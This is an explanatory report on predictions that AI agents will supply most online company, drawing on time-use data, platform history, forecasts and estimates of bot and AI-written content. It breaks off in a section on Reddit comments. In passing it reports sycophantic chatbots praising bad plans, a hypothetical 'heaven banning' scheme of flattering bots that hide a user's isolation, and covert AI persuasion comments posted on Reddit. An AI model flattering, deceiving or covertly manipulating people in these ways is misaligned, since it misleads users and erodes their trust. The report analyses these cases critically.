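# A future in which most online interaction is with AI agents: the predictions, the behaviour of agreeable AI, and its effects on human contact

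## What is predicted, and the background needed to judge it

AI systems that converse in ordinary language now answer questions, write posts and reply to strangers, and many people talk with them for company. Some technologists and critics predict that AI will become most people's usual company online because it is always available, never loses patience and tends to agree, which is not reliably true of friends. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) write in *When Nobody Around Is Real* that bots may soon far outnumber people on social media. The more sweeping "dead internet theory", which they regard as speculative, holds that bots already drive much of what happens online.

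The prediction is that AI will produce most of what people interact with online, whether posts, comments, videos or replies, and that people will have less to do with one another as a result. These are separate claims, and the first could come true without the second. A woman's inbox may fill with automated newsletters and receipts while she writes to the same four friends as before. Contact can also shrink without AI, and in the United States it was shrinking for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Neither a count of machine-made posts nor a survey of lonely people is therefore good evidence for both claims.

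### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through an account or tool of its own, for example by posting or sending messages. An AI companion is a chatbot that people treat as a friend, partner or confidant, as when a teenager tells a chatbot playing her favourite cartoon hero about her day. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Character.AI, where the companions include fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners. People use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for many tasks, and may also come to use it for company, as when a man asks for a soup recipe and then keeps chatting to complain about his boss.

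A social bot is an automated account on an ordinary platform, often passing as a person. An example is an account named "Jenny", with a beach photograph, that replies to every post about an election within seconds. On an AI-populated network, AI openly runs most or all of the accounts other than the user's. For example, someone who posts about a failed driving test on SocialAI, the app that Yu and colleagues studied, gets sympathy from followers they know are AI.

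Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users whether or not they are right. For example, a chatbot might call a user's plan to put her savings into a winter ice-cream stall visionary. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product so that people use it longer, more often or more willingly. A familiar example is a feed that automatically plays the next video. OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that the states suing Meta, which owns Instagram, cited a 2016 internal email that gave "teen time spent" as the overall goal for Instagram. Flattery may well keep people using a product, but a chatbot can flatter users without being designed to hold their attention, so claims about sycophancy and engagement optimisation need separate evidence.

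### Time with friends before chatbots

The best American evidence on contact comes from time diaries. Since 2003, interviewers for a national survey have telephoned people aged 15 and over and asked what they did the previous day, for how long and, for most activities, with whom. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), socialising and communicating took up an average of 35 minutes a day in 2025, down from 41 in 2015. The share of people who did any of it on a given day fell from 38% to 30%. Dividing the minutes by the shares gives nearly two hours for those who did socialise in 2025, slightly more than in 2015. The average therefore fell because people socialised on fewer days, not because they spent less time on the days they did. A government shutdown left a gap of about six weeks in the 2025 diaries, and the Bureau cannot tell how much that affected the figures.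 *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reported that over twenty years the average fell from 45 minutes to 35, and among 15- to 24-year-olds from an hour to 35 minutes.

Those figures include socialising with family. Time with friends has fallen far more steeply. Neal Caren analysed 243,095 diaries and found that it more than halved between 2003 and 2024 (Marginal Revolution, *The End of Friday Nights with Friends*, 2026). Friday night used to be a peak and now looks like an ordinary weeknight, a change Caren dates to the mid-2010s onwards. People did less of every kind of socialising. A chart in the US health department's *National Trends for Social Connection* shows an even larger fall in time with friends, from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. However, interviewers collected no diaries between mid-March and early May 2020, and Our World in Data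 warns that the data for that year are unrepresentative.

People can see less of their friends without being isolated. *Social Isolation in America* (Roth, 2024) used the same diaries to count people who had no social contact at all in a day, and found no clear increase during the 2000s and 2010s. The share was usually around 6 or 7% until the pandemic raised it, according to Society Today's *A Comprehensive Look at Two Decades of Social Isolation in America (2003-2022)*. Time alone did rise. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* (Peng and Bauldry, 2025) tested whether an ageing population could account for this, since older people spend more of the day by themselves. The effects of age, birth year and calendar year are hard to separate because any two of these determine the third, so Peng and Bauldry had to assume that time alone is lowest at about age 35. On that assumption,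 women's time alone outside work still rose from 272 to 314 minutes a day between 2003 and 2022, and men's from 273 to 298. These increases are much smaller than the differences between age groups, but those differences do not explain them.

Part of the lost time may have gone to family. Communication researcher Jeffrey Hall and his colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 Americans in 2025. In the University of Kansas' *Research shows people aren’t lonelier*, he interprets the results as people "subbing a night out with friends for a night in with family". Respondents' most common reason for not seeing friends was money, at 38%. Poor mental health and being too busy or tired each came to about 31%. Pandey lists smartphones, remote work, food delivery, bigger televisions and the closure of places to meet. In *Homebound*, Sharkey likewise says the pandemic sped up a much older drift towards staying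 at home.

Unlike the diaries, one poll found almost no decline in the time young adults spend with friends. In Gallup figures that Nightingale reported in *16% of Americans spend NO TIME with their friends*, adults aged 18 to 34 estimated 11.2 hours a week with friends in 2025, compared with 11.4 in 2004. The diaries are probably the better guide to meeting in person, since it is easier to recall yesterday than to estimate a typical week. Gallup's 2025 figure also averages answers to two questions, one about time with friends in person and one that did not specify, so it may include time online. But the diaries capture texting a friend when it is someone's main activity and miss much of the rest, as *Unmarried and Increasingly Alone*, a study of solitary leisure, acknowledges. Some contact that seems to have vanished may therefore have moved to the phone. All of this evidence is from the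 United States, and *Global Trends and Disparities in Social Isolation* notes that researchers know relatively little about how isolation has changed across the world.

Human contact was already falling before 2022, which makes the prediction about AI harder to test. The earlier trend would have produced a further fall anyway, so only a departure from that trend would be a sign of something new.

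### Feeds without friends

Social media changed in the same years. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta for monopolising "personal social networking", and Meta answered that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Meta, relying on the company's own breakdowns of use from January 2025. Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. In two years, the Facebook share had fallen by almost a quarter and the Instagram share by more than a third. Short videos from strangers, which an algorithm picks for each user, took over most of the space.

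The judge traced the change to six causes. Smartphones made group chats easy, and people often preferred chatting with close friends to making announcements to a thousand acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Recommendation algorithms improved. Users' friend lists went out of date, filling with people they had known at college or met once at a party. TikTok arrived with a feed built around interests instead of friends, and Meta copied it. Finally, posting in public went out of fashion, so the apps had fewer friends' posts to show.

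Meta had a reason to want these percentages low, since a small role for friends supported its defence. The ruling is also under appeal. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) has asked the higher court to vacate it, but its objections are to how the judge defined the market and assessed monopoly power. The percentages are also shares of total time, so if people watch an extra hour of video a day, the share that goes to friends' posts falls even if they read those posts as much as before.

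Even so, this is the nearest thing to a precedent for the supply claim. Within about a decade, friends went from the main source of what people saw to a minor one. AI selected the videos people saw, although other users still made them. The court found that people had largely moved their sharing from posts to private messages, so a typical exchange might now be sending a stranger's video to a friend. Such exchanges could continue much as before if AI also made the videos.

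### Does a new medium take time from people?

The displacement hypothesis is that because a day has a fixed length, some of the time people give to a new medium will come from time with other people. The rival hypothesis is that the medium adds to contact or prepares people for it. For example, someone can arrange a dinner by telephone, and a shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it. Time spent on the medium may also replace television or sleep rather than time with friends.

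Robert Kraut and colleagues published the best-known early test of displacement in 1998. They followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, had smaller social circles and reported more loneliness and depression. When the team returned to these households a few years later, most of the ill effects had faded. In a newer sample, internet use was associated with more social involvement, especially among outgoing people. In 2019 Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing published two tests of displacement by social media, and neither found much support for it. The idea has since been applied to AI companions, and Zhang and colleagues, including Kraut, have recently tested it on Character.AI users.

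The same data can appear to support both hypotheses. A World Economic Forum article (2019) reported that teenagers who used social media more also saw their friends more, yet teenagers as a whole were meeting less. If a group of friends all join Instagram, the outgoing ones might still go out most and also post most, so a comparison between individuals would link using the app with seeing friends more, even if the whole group met less often than before. The same could happen with AI. If two members of a group of five start spending their evenings with a chatbot, the other three have fewer people to go out with, even if they have never used it themselves.

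### Why people respond socially to machines

These predictions are a concern because people respond to chatbots socially, as they did to much cruder machines. The "computers are social actors" research, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others began in the 1990s, showed that people unintentionally apply social habits to computers, such as politeness and assumptions about gender. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings, though they knew it had none.

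A few social cues were enough to trigger an automatic social response, and a modern chatbot gives far more cues. Yu and colleagues cite later researchers who want the theory revised, some of whom place today's systems between tool and person. They also cite work in which people felt less supported once they knew an AI was replying. The automatic response makes it possible for AI to serve as company, but that doesn't mean people will like that company as much as a friend's, or still like it after the first week.

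### How to read the studies

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. Internet companies routinely use the same logic. Facebook withholds advertisements from a small group of users, who spend 7% more time on the platform, according to evidence in the Meta case. If the group was chosen at random, the lack of advertisements is probably the reason. Such a result applies only to the people in the trial and the period it covered. A trial that assigns scattered individuals also misses effects on their friends, which account for much of the harm in the Instagram example.

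A panel study questions the same people two or more times without assigning them to any treatment. It can show what came first, but it cannot rule out a hidden cause. For example, a man whose marriage is failing may both turn to a chatbot and stop seeing friends. People also drop out of panel studies. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 about a year later, and the missing 63% may have fared differently from those who stayed.

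Studies measure loneliness or chatbot use on different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect, which expresses a difference or association in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. In the Zhang study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of chatbot use at the start scored 0.43 of a standard deviation higher a year later, with the other measures held constant. Heavier users therefore had a strong tendency to remain heavier users. Many effects on well-being are nearer 0.1. If daily time with friends had a standard deviation of one hour, an effect of that size would be six minutes.

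## Arguments and forecasts that AI will supply most online company

The Indian entrepreneur Paras Chopra argues in *Social media of the future will be human-to-AI, not human-to-human*, an essay on his blog Inverted Passion, that people with no followers have little reason to keep posting because they get no replies. An AI system could reply to any post as hundreds of different personalities and tailor each reply to what the person wrote. Since most people have few followers, most would come to value this feedback. Bots would also become harder to tell from humans, and anyone who mainly wants likes and comments would have no reason to mind which they came from. In Chopra's "end game", everyone is a superstar inside their own bubble.

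Chopra predicts that AI will produce most of what people interact with online. He thinks people will still seek real contact with one another, but offline, because meeting face to face will be the only way left to prove that you are human. He expects in-person events to benefit as a result. He also expected online communication to shift from text to audio and video, which AI could not yet imitate well when he wrote, though it has since improved.

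The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a reply from AI is worth about as much as one from a person. A stranger's reply is pleasing partly because she could have spent the time on something else. A reply from a bot that answers everyone doesn't show that one post was any better than another, and some users of AI-populated networks get bored with constant praise. Chopra answers that people won't know which replies come from bots, but that gives them reason to value every reply less, including the ones people wrote.

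### Counting the replies

Chopra's future could largely arrive without anyone losing human contact. In a hypothetical example, everyone on a platform posts once a day and writes three replies to other people, so each post gets three replies on average. If the platform then adds ten AI replies to every post, AI writes 10 of every 13 replies, or 77%, although people still write as much as before.

| | Human replies per post | AI replies per post | AI's share of replies |
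|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Platform adds ten AI replies | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| Platform adds ten, and each person writes one reply fewer | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| Platform adds twenty, and people write as before | 3 | 20 | 87% |

AI's share is a poor guide to human contact. It is highest in the last row, where people hear from each other as much as ever, and lower in the row above, where they get a third fewer replies from other humans.

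Human contact falls only if people change what they do. They might read their ten new replies in the time they used to spend answering others. They might feel they have had enough company for one evening. The platform might rank the AI replies first, so that people don't scroll far enough to see the three from humans. Or people might stop answering strangers because they suspect the strangers are bots.

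The averages also don't show who gains. On a real platform, a few popular accounts get most of the replies and many people get none. Chopra has in mind someone who goes from no replies to ten from AI, and who loses nothing directly. But that person may have been writing to other people in the hope of an answer, and may stop writing to them if the bots' replies are satisfying.

Her withdrawal would then affect people who hadn't changed their own habits. Suppose 100 people each post once a day and write three replies to others in the group, so the average post gets three replies. If ten of them keep posting but stop replying, the average drops to 2.7. If the other 90 then wrote only as many replies as they had received the day before, the average would drop to 2.43 the next day and keep falling by 10% a day. Real people wouldn't match replies so exactly, and some would write more to make up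 for the loss. If the ten left altogether, the other 90 would still get three replies each, but from fewer people. That might not matter among strangers, but it would matter a good deal to anyone whose best friend had left.

### Heaven banning

An idea similar to Chopra's bubble had already circulated as a punishment for trolls. In June 2022 Asara Near posted on Twitter what looked like a page of the New York Times about a new Reddit policy, "heaven banning". Cosmos' *Under the banning of heaven* retells the story, in which a man named Albert Tallan loses his job and takes out his frustration on Reddit, where people mock him and call him a troll. Reddit hides his comments from everyone else, and the mockery slowly gives way to praise from bots that only he can see, which the staff call "angels".

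Platforms had long hidden troublesome users' posts without telling them, a practice called shadow banning. Near added AI flattery, which would keep the user from noticing that no other people were there. The page was a provocation, dated 8 August 2024, which was then more than two years in the future, but Near wrote that the AI of the day already made the scheme feasible.

Reddit had no such policy, and no platform is known to have tried one. Cosmos describes the system as real for several paragraphs, including how Reddit's engineers built it, before revealing that the page is fake, so someone who reads only the first half would believe it. Because such a system is meant to go unnoticed by its targets, a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than usual that no platform has used one. But it would be hard to keep secret for long, because users could log out and look for their own comments,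 and employees would talk about it.

The closest real event on Reddit was an experiment by outsiders. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes how researchers from Zurich, without telling members, posted AI-written comments in Change My View, a forum where people state an opinion and have others argue against it. The comments were visible to everyone and meant to persuade, whereas Near's angels only flatter. Reddit suspended the accounts. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, some will presumably stop replying, and the forum will keep losing human contact long after the AI comments have stopped.

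Heaven banning differs from Chopra's future in that it deliberately replaces human company with AI. The AI replies Chopra describes are added to whatever humans write, while a heaven-banned user has no human readers at all. Cosmos worries that a tool built for trolls could be used on anyone, and suggests that a suspicious user type nonsense and see whether the replies stop making sense. That might have worked on the models of 2022, but current ones would still reply coherently.

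### Why companies might replace the people on their platforms

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues that companies have a commercial reason to move everyone towards interacting mostly with AI online, which he calls "antisocial media". Popular creators can demand a share of the money a social media company makes, but if AI can spot a rising style and produce its own version, the company no longer needs to pay them. AI characters are also better suited to selling than a feed of other people's posts, because a character can learn what holds a particular user's attention and what that user is likely to buy. Krueger expects AI-generated video and AI companions to merge, so that someone who enjoys a clip can then chat with the character in it.

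His last step concerns human contact. A person who dislikes all this can refuse to watch AI, but she can't make others watch her. If everyone else spends the evening listening to AI, she has no audience. This is the same loss as in the reply example, except that it involves an audience rather than a circle of friends.

The history of Facebook and Instagram supports the first half of the argument more than the second. On both, strangers' videos had already taken most of the space once filled by friends' posts, and AI would replace those videos first. A viewer who watches a synthetic cooking video instead of a stranger's loses little human contact, though the cook could lose an audience and an income. A reader also objected to Krueger that friends could still send each other the synthetic videos.

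There is also a commercial reason for caution. People stay on a platform they dislike because their friends are there, and a competitor can't easily copy that. A company that replaced those friends with AI characters would lose this advantage. It would have to hope that users stayed because they had grown attached to a character, or because the character had information about them that a rival's character lacked.

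Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Its section on culture starts from the fact that stories, customs and beliefs have so far depended on people to keep them going. A custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to die out, because they abandon it or have nobody to pass it on to. If AI systems also come to write the stories, choose which ones spread and discuss them with each other, harmful customs become less likely to die out this way, and a culture could thrive without benefiting people. Krueger adds that people whose friends are mostly AI would find it harder to resist when companies ask for more power.

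This argument about culture is speculative and has no timetable. Unusually, it doesn't depend on people being lonely. They could see their friends every night and still have the problem if most of what they talked about had come from AI. The argument requires only the claim about supply, whereas Krueger's point about losing your audience also requires people to turn away from one another.

### The friends people say they want

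Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that people want more connection than they have and that AI could supply some of it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like far more, "something like 15", a number that the statistics blog FlowingData finds ridiculous. He said AI would "probably not" replace connections made in person, because he thinks those are better in many ways when people can have them. He has also suggested that people could use chatbots to practise difficult conversations.

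The first number is also doubtful. Quartz guessed that Zuckerberg was referring to a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, in which 40% of American adults said they had three or fewer close friends, including 8% with none, and 38% said they had five or more. The median was therefore four, and a broader definition of friendship would presumably give a higher count.

Even if people want more friends, they may not want AI ones. Zuckerberg himself said that at some point people are too busy to deal with anyone else. Lack of money was the most common reason for not seeing friends in Jeffrey Hall's survey. A chatbot would get around that problem and is available at any hour, but it wouldn't give people more time.

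Justin McLeod, then the head of the dating app Hinge, objected that AI friends undermine human connection and compared them to fatty food, according to Fortune (2025). One way to read the comparison is that loneliness works like hunger, in that its unpleasantness makes people look for company. If a chatbot eases the loneliness, a lonely man might stay in on a night when he would otherwise have called someone. Both executives had a commercial interest in the question, since Meta makes AI characters and Hinge depends on people wanting to meet other people.

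Most users of AI companions seem to agree with Zuckerberg that human company is better. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 59% of them said they would rather talk with friends or family. This is evidence against the idea that people will choose AI because it is better company. But people don't always get, or choose, what they prefer. They may turn to an AI companion because it takes little effort, just as many people order a takeaway even though they like a home-cooked dinner better.

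### Could AI be the better friend?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes the boldest version of the case in *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can. Barnett argues that once AGI has made everyone rich, AI systems will be friends, partners and rivals in their own right, and plausibly "the vast majority of people's social connections". He is responding to the view that people will then have only status among themselves left to compete over.

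His argument has four steps. First, he sees no reason why a mind that runs on silicon should be less real as a friend than one that runs on a brain. Second, the flaws that put people off today's systems, such as poor long-term memory, are temporary. (Several chatbots can already carry some information from one conversation to the next.) Third, companies can train AI to have the qualities people value in a friend, including patience, humour and empathy, without people's lapses, so AI should end up being better company than humans. Fourth, once people find these relationships fulfilling, attitudes will change, slowly at first, much as they did with smartphones.

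To support the first step, Barnett asks the reader to imagine discovering that a close friend had been a robot all along. He thinks most people would be very confused but would not stop caring. He may be right, but the friendship in his example began and deepened while one friend believed the other was human. The example suggests that an attachment can survive the discovery. It is less useful for predicting whether people will form an attachment when they know from the first day that they are talking to an AI, which is how nearly all AI friendships now begin.

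One of several objections in the comments under the post concerns the third step. The commenter argues that an AI friend trained to please would be too pliable, with no life of its own. A company could train it to seem more independent, which might make it a more interesting companion. But the company would be doing so because users like independence, so the independence would be one more way of pleasing them. The commenter calls this a superstimulus, an exaggerated imitation that triggers a natural response more strongly than the real thing.

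Another commenter raises the related question of whether AGIs would want to date humans at all, and asks whether it would be right to build a conscious being whose central motive is to want a particular person. Part of the pleasure of someone's company is that they could have said no, and an AI that can't refuse doesn't offer that. An AI that can refuse may sometimes do so, which would make it more like an ordinary friend than the one without human shortcomings that Barnett describes.

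How much it matters that AI affection is engineered depends on whether people care where affection comes from or only how it feels. Dogs suggest that the origin may not matter much. People bred them over thousands of years to be fond of humans, and few owners value their dog's affection less because of it. But few owners would say their dog has replaced their friends. The comparison suggests that people could value AI company a good deal and still keep it in a separate category. AI company would then be common without making up most of anyone's social life.

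Barnett's fourth step may also take longer than he thinks. One commenter points to nuclear power, which the commenter thinks was better than most alternatives in the 1960s but which the public rejected out of a disgust at radiation that had little to do with the actual risk. People could react similarly to artificial minds. The smartphone comparison is also imperfect, because phones spread partly by connecting people to friends who already had one, and nobody needs an AI friend to reach a human one. But disgust at nuclear power could shut down a reactor through politics, whereas a person who wants an AI companion needs no one else's approval and can keep it private.

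Some people defend AI relationships as good in themselves for those who have nobody else. The most developed version of this argument, also from the comments on Barnett's post, concerns people who are insecure in relationships. They expect rejection, so they cling, lash out or go cold, and other people back away. This confirms their fear and deprives them of the good experiences that might have changed their expectations. An AI that always responded well and patiently could break this cycle. Once they expected rejection less, they might do better with humans.

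The commenter admits to speculating, and notes that the most insecure people are also the most resistant to change. Another reader doubts that receiving validation makes people secure. Someone who has learned to expect endless patience also may not cope well with a friend who is tired and snappish. Critics of AI romance fear that a young man who has spent a year with an ideal AI girlfriend will find real women disappointing. After some months with an AI companion, lonely users should have more human contact if the defence is right and less if the critics are.

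For someone who is housebound or among the 8% without a close friend, an AI may be better than no company, and it has little human contact to displace. Knox (2025), a paper on the harmful traits of AI companions, also acknowledges that they may bring substantial benefits. But companies offer the same product to everyone, including people whose friendships it could displace.

### What forecasters expect

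These arguments include no numbers, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides some. The authors' organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. About once a month, the experts answer five or six questions about the future of AI and explain their reasoning. The institute pays them $2,000 a year for full participation and gives prizes for accuracy. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

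For a quantity such as a percentage, each expert gives three numbers. The middle number is the median, which the expert thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The expert sees a 25% chance that the outcome will be below the low number and a 25% chance that it will be above the high one. Readers can then distinguish disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty.

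In the third round of the survey, experts were asked what share of American adults would say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. They saw a July 2025 poll that put the figure at 6%.

| Year | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts' forecasts | Typical expert's low and high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8–15% | 7–15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11–25% | 10–25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16–40% | 15–45% |

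A tenth of the experts forecast more than 60% for 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts, while the median member of the public expected 20%. The experts who gave high figures pointed to widespread loneliness, teenagers' heavier use, and AI in cars, kitchens and glasses, which could turn companionship into many small exchanges through the day. One compared AI companionship with Facebook, which about half of American adults were using daily in 2021. The experts who gave low figures expected stigma, regulation after suicides linked to chatbots, and older people's reluctance to limit use. One reasoned that if the market is the roughly one in four adults who get therapy, use should level off at about that share.

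In the paper's summary, companionship includes emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships, so a woman who complains to ChatGPT about her boss for five minutes and then goes out with friends counts the same as a man who talks to nobody but his Replika. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) restates the forecast as the share of adults who will use "an AI companion" daily, which sounds narrower. The forecast also covers how many people use AI for company, not how much of their company AI supplies. If the median forecast is right, 70% of adults will not be using AI for companionship every day in 2040, so the experts expect AI to fall well short of being most people's usual company.

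The experts may be underestimating the pace of the technology. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a survey round held in April and May 2026. The median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts had also raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040 since the previous summer. But much of their disagreement about companionship was over whether people will want it, and more capable models only partly settle that question.

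The institute's account of the 2026 round gives no new forecast for companionship, but the panel did answer a question about how AI will affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships with one another over the next 20 years. Among experts, 68.4% expected that ability to get worse, as did 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters. In Pew surveys from 2024, reported by Stanford HAI, only 22% of AI experts and 7% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on personal relationships. Repeating the 2025 poll would test the typical expert's forecast that five times as many people will use AI daily for companionship by 2040. The forecast about relationships is harder to check, because people's ability to form them and the time they spend together could change independently.

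## Measurements of how much online activity is automated

In early 2021 a user called IlluminatiPirate posted "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake" on a small web forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. The post collected suspicions that had circulated on other forums for years, such as that the same threads and replies kept reappearing. The full theory holds that this is deliberate, and the encyclopaedia article *Dead Internet theory* quotes a definition in which AI generates much of what people see online "to manipulate the world population".

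Nobody has produced evidence of such a plot, but researchers can measure how much bots and AI contribute. The Atlantic's *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* describes Twitter accounts with similar names and pictures that posted variations on "i hate texting" and got from 16,000 to more than 48,000 likes. Anyone who wants a following can do this without a conspiracy, by automating an account and copying what is already popular. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Spam Isn’t the ‘Dead Internet’* instead calls Facebook a "zombie internet", where bots mix with people and with accounts that people used to run.

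People who think the dead internet theory has come true often confuse requests for web pages, accounts run by software, and posts or replies written by AI. A search engine's crawler requests pages but has no account and posts nothing. An automated account that reposts a newspaper's headlines may contain no AI text. A manager who has ChatGPT write his LinkedIn post is publishing AI text from an ordinary account. Navas' Tips' *Welcome to the Dead Internet* (2026) lists a figure for posts (90%) and one for requests (57.5%) as if both measured how much of the internet is dead.

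### Requests for web pages

When someone opens a web page, their browser sends a request to the computer that stores it. Automated programs, or bots, can send the same request without anyone looking at the page. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, estimates how many requests come from people and how many from bots. According to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), it attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages to bots in June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that bots wouldn't make more than half of requests until the end of 2027. By late August their share was 61.9%, Fortune (2026) reported.

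Thales, which sells protection against bots, puts them at 53% of traffic. Its figure is lower partly because it is older, as Thales's *Bad Bot Report* (2026) covers the whole of 2025. Osmonbekov writes that Thales dates the crossover to 2023, three years before Cloudflare does. Each company sees only its own customers' traffic and has its own rules for recognising a bot. Small differences in those rules can change the date considerably, because the bot share in Thales's data has risen slowly. It was 51% in 2024, according to *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says* (Williams, 2026). At two percentage points a year, a company that classed an extra 3% of traffic as bots would date the crossover a year and a half earlier. Errors of that size are plausible, since Osmonbekov cites research in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7 to 15% of real traffic, and AI agents that imitate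 human browsing can go undetected.

Neither date marks when machines took over conversation. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's own report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, found that in June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose the company could identify were made to collect material for training AI. Those crawlers copy pages and don't talk to anyone. AI assistants also multiply requests. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen says that a research agent might run 20 searches to answer one question. A man who used to open three pages about ferry times may now ask an assistant that opens 20, which increases automated traffic without changing how many people he talks to.

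More of the growth now comes from agents that click links and fill in forms. The security firm HUMAN found that traffic from these agents grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. But crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, and agents that fill in forms are usually doing something closer to shopping than to conversation.

Automated requests could still affect human contact indirectly. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of site fell by as much as 40% in under a year. If people stop visiting a forum because an assistant summarises it, fewer people are there to answer questions.

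### Accounts run by software

In 2025, Lynnette Ng and Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University published one of the largest academic estimates of bot activity. They ran a bot-detection program on tweets by about 200 million users discussing seven events, and attributed roughly 20% of the conversation to bots. People have more reason to run bots during elections and pandemics than in a gardening group, so the figure probably overstates how often someone meets a bot in ordinary use.

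Platforms publish much lower numbers, but these count fake accounts rather than automated activity. *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026) reports Meta's claim that about 4% of its more than three billion monthly users are fake. A person may be running a fake account. When X began showing which country each account operates from, an account called Maga Nadine, with 390,000 followers, turned out to be in Morocco, but its location doesn't reveal whether a person or a program was writing the posts. Some bots also aren't fake accounts, such as one that automatically posts earthquake warnings.

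The two figures would be compatible even if they counted bots on the same platform. Suppose 4 of every 100 accounts are bots that post six times a day, and the other 96 are people who post once a day. The bots then write 24 of the 120 daily posts, or 20%. A small number of automated accounts can therefore write a large share of the posts in a discussion, which a count of accounts doesn't measure.

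### What a detector's percentage means

Researchers and companies use detectors to estimate how much text AI writes. Some detectors learn from examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT, use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Both kinds miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text.

Suppose AI writes 5% of 10,000 posts, and a detector catches 90% of AI posts but also flags 5% of human ones. It correctly flags 450 of the 500 AI posts and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 human posts. The total is 925, so the detector reports 9.25%, nearly twice the true share, and 51% of the flagged posts are human. The same detector does much better where AI text is common:

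| True AI share | Share the detector reports | Share of flagged posts that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 40% | 39% | 8% |

If both error rates are known, the true share can be calculated as (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate). In the example, that is 4.25 ÷ 85, or 5%. But error rates vary with language, length and subject, so a rate measured on news articles may be wrong for Reddit comments. Text from before ChatGPT can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, because people wrote nearly all of it and almost anything a detector flags there is a false alarm.

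Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used older pages in this way. They sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, ran two detectors and corrected for both kinds of error. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in only 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026.

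The gap may come partly from AI text that the detector behind the lower figure missed, since that figure isn't corrected for misses. If missed text were the whole explanation, the detector would have to be catching only about four in ten AI pages, so the two teams may also differ in how much AI editing they count. Language can't explain the gap, because the lower figure comes from English-language pages, where Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common. False alarms aren't the main reason either, since the same detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in January 2021, according to Pew Research Center.

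Some of these pages get more visits than others. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of dog walkers and roofing contractors, and on 11.6% from the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. AI's share of what people read is therefore probably lower than its share of pages. And when AI writes a roofer's website, it may not be replacing any conversation between the roofer and his readers.

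### AI text on Reddit

Replies are closer to the kind of interaction the prediction describes. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied comments in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. Because detectors work poorly on short text, they kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left 9 million of 38 million. They ran Fast-DetectGPT on these and counted a comment as AI-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99%.

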